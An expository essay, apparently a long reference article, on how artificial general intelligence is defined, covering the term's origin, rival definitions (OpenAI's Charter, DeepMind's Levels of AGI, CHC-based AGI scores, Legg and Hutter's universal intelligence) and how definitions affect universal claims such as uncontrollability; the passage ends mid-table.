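# Defining artificial general intelligence and scoping universal claims about it

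## The origin of the term and the choices every definition makes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent at a broad range of tasks rather than just one. People disagree about how broad the range must be and how competent the system must be, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same product. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). But the ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Astra had nearly completed, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

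The definition of AGI matters because people act on it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that governments and the largest technology companies make important decisions based on what they think AGI will involve. The definition also matters because people make sweeping claims about all AGI, such as that nobody can control it, and whether such a claim is true depends partly on which systems the term covers.

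### From a military forecast to a book title

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud was writing mainly about arms races, and he worried that self-replicating factories, or any weapons industry that ran without people, would push rival states to build up arms and strike first. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in practically any industrial or military job that calls for intelligence. His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

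The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's 1997 paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had previously worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* gives this account and adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, said in an interview for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Goertzel also misdates the book's publication to 2005. The publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the hardcover to November 2006. These discrepancies don't change the outline, which is that a small group reinvented the phrase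 about five years after Gubrud used it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the coinage to the mid-20th century, but that date fits the ambition to build such AI better than it fits the term.

The group wanted a name that would contrast its work with "narrow AI", the term Pennachin and Goertzel applied to most of the field in the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They meant programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. They wrote that AGI had been the field's original aim, and that researchers had mostly dropped it because it proved so hard. Their list of requirements for a general system emphasized learning. Such a system should solve problems without being restricted to one domain, in the sense that a person can. It should learn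 from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new kinds of problems as it encounters them. The list sets no score or pass mark. A later chapter by Wang and Goertzel, *Introduction*, moves further from a pass-or-fail test by using "AGI" for research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. On that usage, AGI is a field of research, as chemistry is, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has arrived.

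Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, objected to the contrast. She told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that the term was "a pejorative" because it divided colleagues into those doing the real work and those wasting their time on games. She also noted that the supposedly lesser projects later helped the field advance. Later developments support Bryson's view more than that of Pennachin and Goertzel, who doubted that solving narrow problems in isolation would contribute as much as people believed. Developers first trained large language models, the systems that brought AGI into everyday talk, on the single task of predicting the next word in a text. However, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting text well takes so much knowledge of the world that it was never really a narrow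 task. He may be right, but hardly anyone could have told in advance which tasks were narrow in that sense.

### Neighboring terms

Several other terms overlap with AGI, and writers often swap one for another.

*Human-level AI* means AI that performs as well as people, whereas AGI originally specified only a breadth of ability. Early advocates of AGI expected machines to pass the human level without stopping there. Goertzel (2007) disliked the phrase "human-level AI", and nineteen years later he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "The human level is an arbitrary point."

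*Strong AI* has two meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. In philosophy, it is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and John Searle gave the thesis that name in order to attack it. A system could meet Gubrud's definition without having a mind in Searle's sense.

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds people in practically every field, and people often conflate AGI with it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's site, equates the two. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or are asking about consciousness. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

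*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition depends on a system's effects, a fairly narrow system could in principle qualify, and a general one would not if nobody deployed it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, preferred the term *powerful AI* in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found "AGI" imprecise and too associated with science fiction. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks through the same interfaces as a remote worker, and runs in millions of copies.

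### Five choices inside one short definition

A popular short definition has it that an AGI can do any intellectual task a human can. It sounds exact, but anyone who wants to apply it has to settle five things:

- which tasks count
- which humans supply the comparison
- how well the system must perform
- what resources and tools it may use
- what counts as the system: a model, a model in a test setup (the software around it, including its memory and tools), or everything a company runs, taken together

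Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised much the same questions about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

**Tasks.** The word "intellectual" excludes physical tasks, which some earlier predictions and tests included. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a test often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Physical tasks dropped out of definitions as robots lagged behind software. Science News traces the narrowing from anything a person can do, to anything a person can do at a computer, to most of the "economically valuable" part of that. Johnson objects that the last step introduces a value judgment, since wages, regulation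 and what a society chooses to reward help determine which work is economically valuable.

The word "any" can also be read strictly or loosely. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure disqualifies the system if "any" means every single task, but hardly matters if it means most tasks or tasks of every broad kind. A strict reading also includes open-ended work, which has no answer key to check against. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected "loads of problems" with such work in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

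**Comparison group.** "A human" could mean the median adult, a skilled professional, or the best person alive at each task. If the definition covers every task that *some* human can do, the system must prove theorems like a leading mathematician and translate poetry like a leading translator, a standard no human has ever met. A definition limited to tasks that nearly *every* adult can do requires no advanced mathematics.

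A comparison group that looks ordinary can hide further decisions. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public for its test without selecting them for skill at puzzles. But the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished that level, which is a harder standard than the median among everyone who tried. An older worry concerns using people as the standard at all. Pennachin and Goertzel thought human intelligence "not all that general", because so much of it serves the situations in which people evolved, such as recognizing what they see and dealing with one another. A machine with different strengths could be just as general and still fail a test modeled on human abilities.

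**Performance.** "Can do" might mean that the system succeeded once in a hundred attempts, or that an employer could rely on it every day. It might also include speed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could have done himself, but did them faster. Someone who counts speed as part of performance will call that superhuman, while someone who cares about the range of things a system can do will call it no advance on Goertzel. Performance on tasks the system has practiced also differs from the ability to learn new ones, which ARC Prize's definition of AGI focuses on.

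**Resources and tools.** A person doing an intellectual task usually has paper, and often a computer. Anyone defining AGI must decide whether the machine gets them too and, if so, whether the people it is compared with do. On ARC Prize's test, Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9 percent in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. A definition can also limit the resources used in learning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. The phrase "can do any intellectual task" doesn't rule out a system that learned so inefficiently, so Bach must be using a different definition, one that limits the data.

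**The system.** ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code. The human testers had no such help, so the foundation attributed those results to the model and its tools together. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in the plural, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a company might meet the definition with several specialized systems, such as a chess program and a coding agent, none of them general. Brockman's remarks at the launch allow this reading. He said he believed that *OpenAI* had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether *Astra* qualified.

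If each of the five choices had only three options, the short definition could be read in 3⁵ = 243 ways. People would defend only a few of these readings, but those few differ enough to cause confusion.

### What a claim about all AGI says

A universal claim is a claim about every member of a class, including members that nobody has built yet. Claims about all AGI have this form:

> For every system x, if x is AGI, then x has property P.

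The *domain* of a claim such as "no AGI is controllable" is the set of things the claim is about, here all present and future systems that count as AGI. A *counterexample* is a member of the domain that lacks the claimed property, and one is enough to make the claim false. A perfectly obedient chess program is not evidence against the claim, because it is not AGI and so falls outside the domain.

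One can reject a proposed counterexample by denying either that the system lacks P or that it is AGI. The second denial requires no new facts about the system, only a stricter definition of AGI.

Two people could agree on every fact about existing machines and still disagree about whether a claim about AGI is true, because they define the term differently. One example is the claim that no operator can switch off an AGI. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the large language models of the time were already AGI. If they are right, the claim is false, because companies have retired models of that generation. But if "AGI" means a system that outperforms the best humans at everything, the claim doesn't cover those models, so retiring them doesn't refute it.

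If every system that meets one definition of AGI also meets a second, looser one, then a claim that holds for all systems under the looser definition also holds for all systems under the stricter one, but not necessarily the reverse. Narrowing the definition therefore makes a universal claim safer but less informative, because the claim rules out fewer possibilities. Many definitions of AGI are not related in this way. One system might outperform people at most paid work yet learn new skills far less efficiently than they do, while another might learn quickly but know little. A proof about all AGI under a definition based on paid work therefore does not guarantee the same result for all AGI under a definition based on learning efficiency.

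A definition of AGI can also include part of the property that a claim about AGI is meant to establish. Pennachin and Goertzel described AGI as a program that "controls itself autonomously", with its own worries and predispositions. From that definition, one can easily conclude that people cannot fully control AGI, but the conclusion reveals little about any actual machine. Gubrud's definition includes no such autonomy. He was frightened partly by the prospect of a war machine that would carry out its orders "without delay or resistance".

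## Definitions that compare a system with people

When Brockman and Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. Several definitions existed, most of them based on whether a system performs as well as people. OpenAI's definition compares the two at paid work, while Google DeepMind's compares them task by task. A definition that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published with 32 co-authors in 2025 compares them on the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure. These definitions are not equivalent, because a system can do well on mental tests and badly at a week's work, or the reverse.

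### Paid work

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A news report from that month, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), paraphrased this as making machines smarter than people, but the definition doesn't mention intelligence. Each phrase in the definition needs interpreting.

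OpenAI did not specify how little supervision counts as "highly autonomous". It also left unclear whether the phrase describes what a system could do alone or what its operators let it do. Under the second reading, a company could keep its product from counting as AGI by making a person approve every step, even if the product's abilities stayed the same. The first reading avoids this problem, and it doesn't imply that people can't control the system. A night-shift nurse works with a great deal of autonomy and still follows the hospital's instructions. So the Charter's definition, unlike Pennachin and Goertzel's, leaves open whether people can control AGI.

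"Outperform" requires a system to do better than people, not just match them, but it doesn't require the system to cost less. A system that drafted better contracts than any lawyer, at ten times the fee, would outperform lawyers even though few clients would hire it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey definition that does include cost, requiring machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers.

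The hardest phrase to interpret is "most economically valuable work", because people can count work in different ways. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do physical work for $30,000 a year each and 40 work at computers for $80,000 each. An AI system that outperforms all the computer workers and none of the others outperforms 40 percent of the workers, who earn 64 percent of the wages ($3.2 million out of $5 million). The system meets the definition if "most" refers to pay, but not if it refers to people.

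A definition could avoid this by leaving out physical work. In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that OpenAI meant to leave it out, because the company shut down its robotics division in 2021. But the shutdown is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in a document from 2018, when it was still working on robots.

Another objection is that "most work" changes as the economy does, partly because of AI itself. Suppose the system in the example does computer work so cheaply that the going rate falls by three quarters. Computer work is then worth $0.8 million out of $2.6 million, or 31 percent. The system has lost no abilities, but it no longer outperforms people at most work, measured by value. One reply is to fix the list of jobs and wages at a particular date, such as 2018, though OpenAI did not choose one. Whether a system qualified would then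 no longer depend on changes in the economy, but the definition would exclude any work that people invented after that date.

People also disagree about what evidence would show that a system meets the definition. Aguilera Briones argues that we can't tell whether a system meets a definition of this kind without evidence that AI is replacing labor. Morris and colleagues consider this dependence on deployment a flaw, because law, ethics or social resistance could keep a system from doing work it is capable of. They would rather measure what a system could do. The Charter's wording allows this, since a system can outperform workers without replacing any. The most direct test would be to draw tasks at random from all paid work, in proportion to what people earn for them, and give the system and experienced workers the same instructions. Judges would then compare the results without knowing who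 produced which.

Nobody has run a test on that scale. A smaller one is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety created with the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 self-contained freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is as good or better, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index launched. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The index is more lenient than the Charter in one respect, because it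 counts ties as successes.

Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to testing a whole job by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both results come from a single small employer, so they are weak evidence about the economy as a whole. They do show that a model can lead on standard tests and still fall short at work. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to benchmarks that include only easily graded tasks, and to developers who train models for the benchmark.

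Researchers also disagree about which tasks to use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to select work by its share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. That selection makes sense for tracking where the best models matter most, but it would not suit the Charter's definition, in which "most" weights an ordinary office job by its pay.

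Even a perfect measurement of paid work might miss part of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues give emotional intelligence and artistic creativity as examples of abilities without a well-defined price. They add that markets reward these abilities indirectly, such as when an artist sells a book or a perceptive manager becomes a chief executive. But much of what people do with such abilities is unpaid, including most of the work of raising children.

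OpenAI has not kept to one wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without defining AGI.

### Tasks and percentiles

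Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions, including the Charter's, and concluded that AGI should not be defined by a single threshold. They proposed "Levels of AGI", modeled on the car industry's scale for rating self-driving. The framework is a grid with levels of performance as rows and two columns for narrow and general systems. Narrow systems handle a clearly limited set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

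| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small online tasks) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
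| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the standard it meets on *most* cognitive tasks. The leading chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI" because they were weaker at most other tasks, such as mathematics and factual accuracy. The September 2025 revision of their paper keeps that assessment of 2023 models and renames Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso".

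The grid makes it possible to rank other people's definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging, and they think Competent AGI fits what most earlier writers had in mind. They match the Charter with Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, requires a system to be as good as most human *experts* at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This standard would also fall somewhere above Competent. He adds that it excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

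The levels from Competent upward are nested, because any system at the 99th percentile on most tasks is also above the 50th. Someone who says that no AGI can be controlled could therefore use the grid to state the lowest level the claim covers.

The percentiles depend on who is in the sample. Suppose 1,000 adults take a programming test, and only 100 of them can program. An AI system beats the 900 who can't and 30 of the programmers. It has outperformed 93 percent of adults, which would rate it Expert, but only 30 percent of programmers, which is below Competent. To avoid this problem, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who aren't fluent in English. This helps, but it is often unclear who has a skill. If the sample of programmers includes everyone who once took an introductory course, the same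 system will rank higher.

The comparison also depends on which tools the people in the sample have. Morris and colleagues suggest that a fair comparison for a self-driving car is a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. As people do more of their work with AI, this kind of human baseline will rise along with the systems being measured.

The columns are vaguer than the rows. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that make a system general or specify what share of them it must master. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this treats generality as all or nothing. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels by how many kinds of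 task a system has mastered. That seems right, because a system that can do half of all office tasks doesn't fit naturally into either of two columns. But adding columns doesn't settle which tasks to count.

Unlike OpenAI, Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the definition and put it on a separate scale, with six levels that describe how people use a system: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A person using a tool controls the whole task and hands over the tedious parts. A consultant does substantial work, but only when asked, and an agent is fully autonomous. Greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy without requiring it, so people could use even an Exceptional AGI as a tool.

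Morris and colleagues assume that an agent at their highest level of autonomy can act in line with people's aims without constant oversight and consult them when appropriate. A powerful system that ran unsupervised and ignored its operators would therefore not count as a successful example of that level, so anyone arguing about control has to describe such a system separately.

### Mental abilities

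In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive abilities rather than jobs, as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests.

The theory grew out of factor analysis, a statistical technique. Psychologists give many people many different mental tests. When people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, psychologists treat both scores as signs of a shared underlying ability. Decades of this work produced a hierarchy, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes. General intelligence is at the top, 16 broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing come below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. Hendrycks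 and colleagues left out six of the 16, mainly physical and sensory ones such as smell and touch, and reorganized the rest into ten. Each of the ten counts for 10 percent of an "AGI score", and 100 percent means AGI.

They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
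| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to composing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently, without making them up | 4 | 4 |
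| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper scored GPT-5 at 58 percent, and some later work still uses that number. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores of 27 and 57 percent, for models that others have since overtaken.

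The most striking result is that both models scored zero for memory storage. The tests require a system to recall, for example, an address the user mentioned earlier that day or what the two of them discussed the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inability a kind of amnesia. They acknowledge that users get around it by pasting large amounts of text into each conversation, but they think this hides the weakness and fails on tasks lasting days or weeks.

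The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 percent represents mastery of everything on the paper's list. The sample questions range from calculus to the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would miss some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole battery to a sample of adults, so nobody knows what a typical well-educated person would score. It is quite possible that most people would not meet this definition of AGI.

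A deeper objection is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. The number of digits a person can repeat is informative about their reasoning because the limits of human working memory affect both. A simple recording program can repeat a million digits but can't reason. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that anyone who wants to use human tests on computers should first check whether the tests are suitable. The test questions, or very similar ones, may also have been in a model's training data.

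Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that an evaluator can reword a question or switch to a newer test. They also test narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one area is less likely to hide a weakness in another. Rewording protects against memorized answers, but it doesn't establish that digit recall has the same significance in a language model as in a person. That would require showing that the model's score predicts its performance on other tasks.

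The objection is stronger against high scores than against low ones. A system with a perfect mathematics score might lack other abilities that a person with the same score would usually have. But a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation lacks an ability people have, whatever the test was originally for.

### The averaging problem

Adding up ten scores worth 10 points each amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. A system that scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth therefore gets 900 ÷ 10 = 90 percent, the same as a system that scores 90 percent on everything. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize their own method for this, noting that a system could score 90 percent overall with a zero for memory storage and be severely limited in practice.

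The geometric mean, for which one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, separates the two systems:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0, but (90¹⁰)^(1/10) = 90.

The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and it is extremely sensitive to changes in scores near zero. If the first system improves from 0 to 10 percent on its weakest ability, its arithmetic mean rises from 90 to 91, while its geometric mean rises from 0 to about 79.

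Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise. Both means belong to a family with one adjustable number, p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, with lower values being stricter. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the system's lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati saw no reason to pick one value, so he averaged the results over the range from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from the earlier figure of 58 percent at p = 1 to 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0, and roughly 0 at −0.5 and −1. Its overall score is 24 percent, compared with 7 percent for GPT-4.

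Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean hides gaps, but replacing it with the geometric mean creates other problems. GPT-5 scored 0 on memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati gets 16 by substituting a tiny positive number for the zero. Substituting 1 percent instead would give about 39. Few memory tests could reliably distinguish a system at 1 percent from one at 0, so the score depends heavily on the choice of floor.

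The zero also depends on how one divides the abilities. The CHC list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Merging the two gives GPT-5 a score of 20 percent on long-term memory and a geometric mean of about 54 across the nine resulting scores. But the list also separates reaction time from processing speed, and GPT-5 got no points on the reaction-time tests, so making that split as well would bring back a zero.

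Fourati offers two arguments for the stricter measure. The first is that human abilities depend on each other, so a severe deficit in one tends to impair the whole. This is often true, but a person with profound amnesia can still hold an intelligent conversation, and a geometric mean of 0 seems a poor description of that person. The second is that the new scores agree better with results on difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, which is closer to the model's new score of 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities and can be close by chance.

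If the threshold for AGI is 100 percent, the choice of mean doesn't affect which systems qualify, because no score can exceed 100 and every mean in Fourati's family reaches 100 only when all the scores do. The choice does matter for measuring how close a system is to AGI, or for applying a lower threshold such as 90. For these purposes, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend looking at all ten scores alongside the total.

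### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), proposes giving each system a "cognitive profile" instead of a total score. The profile shows where the system stands relative to people on each of ten faculties. Three of the paper's authors, including Shane Legg, also worked on *Levels of AGI*.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but treats attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. It omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections.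 Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to measure speed, since a very slow system, such as one that takes six hours to book a flight, isn't much use.

The system first attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Evaluators keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party audits them. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high school diploma in the United States). Every faculty has the same comparison group, whereas Levels of AGI uses a different set of skilled adults for each task. Using one group makes the percentiles easier to interpret. A given percentile is also usually easier to reach, because most people in the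 sample won't be skilled at any particular task.

A profile can still mislead, because a system above the median on all ten faculties may match fewer than half of people on all ten at once. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but the people it matches differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be below the median on all ten, so a system just above the median would match almost no one on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, though still less than half. The problem mostly disappears at the 99th percentile. At most 1 percent of people beat such a system on any one faculty, so at most 10 percent beat it on one or more of the ten, and it matches at least 90 percent on all of them.

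Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model by itself. They also want to judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of the mechanism. A chatbot that saves notes and consults them the next day could do well by that standard, while Hendrycks and colleagues might dismiss the notes as a workaround. Burnell and colleagues admit that, under their approach, a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, and a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can go online. They suggest deciding such cases test by test and giving the human participants the same tools.

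The profile covers only what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues treat its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks or how far it shares human values, as a separate subject that needs its own tests. Two systems with identical profiles could therefore differ in whether they follow instructions.

The paper gives profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests didn't exist. The largest gaps were in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build tests that would help fill these gaps, hosted on Kaggle, a site for data science contests.

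## Definitions by learning ability and by mathematical generality

The definitions based on paid work, percentiles and mental tests all compare what a system can already do with what people can do. Some researchers leave people out and define intelligence mathematically, across every environment a computer could simulate. Others keep people as the standard but measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Both groups are trying to define "general", and their attempts have led several critics to argue that the word has no meaning.

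### A score over every environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for Goertzel's book, developed the best-known mathematical definition with Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. In the paper, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but a good learner would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

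They then combined an agent's results in all environments into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule for picking the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is a single environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
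- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
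- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

E is infinite, so the environments can't all count equally and need weights. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as the basis for a definition of intelligence. One reason for doubt is that simple environments may not be the most important ones, even if simple explanations are the best. For example, running a hospital matters more than playing tic-tac-toe but takes far longer to describe.

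The formula gives sensible answers in clear cases. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score, since much of the human brain specializes in processing sensory input. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

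No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to work as a test. Mathematicians, for example, find their definition of randomness useful even though no finite set of tests can fully check it. The reply is fair, but the formula also sets no minimum score, so anyone using it to define AGI would have to choose one. An agent's score would still depend on which universal Turing machine is used to define K.

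### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's definition uses the language of a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program (a universal Turing machine). A toy case shows how much the choice of language can matter.

Suppose there are only two environments. Switch rewards an agent for alternating between two actions, and Maze rewards it for finding an exit. Agent A gets the full reward of 1 in Switch and nothing in Maze, while agent B does the opposite. On one reference machine, Switch has a complexity of 2 bits and Maze 5. Another machine has a built-in instruction for mazes and none for alternation, so the complexities swap. (Real programs would be longer, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

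| Reference machine | K(Switch) | K(Maze) | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
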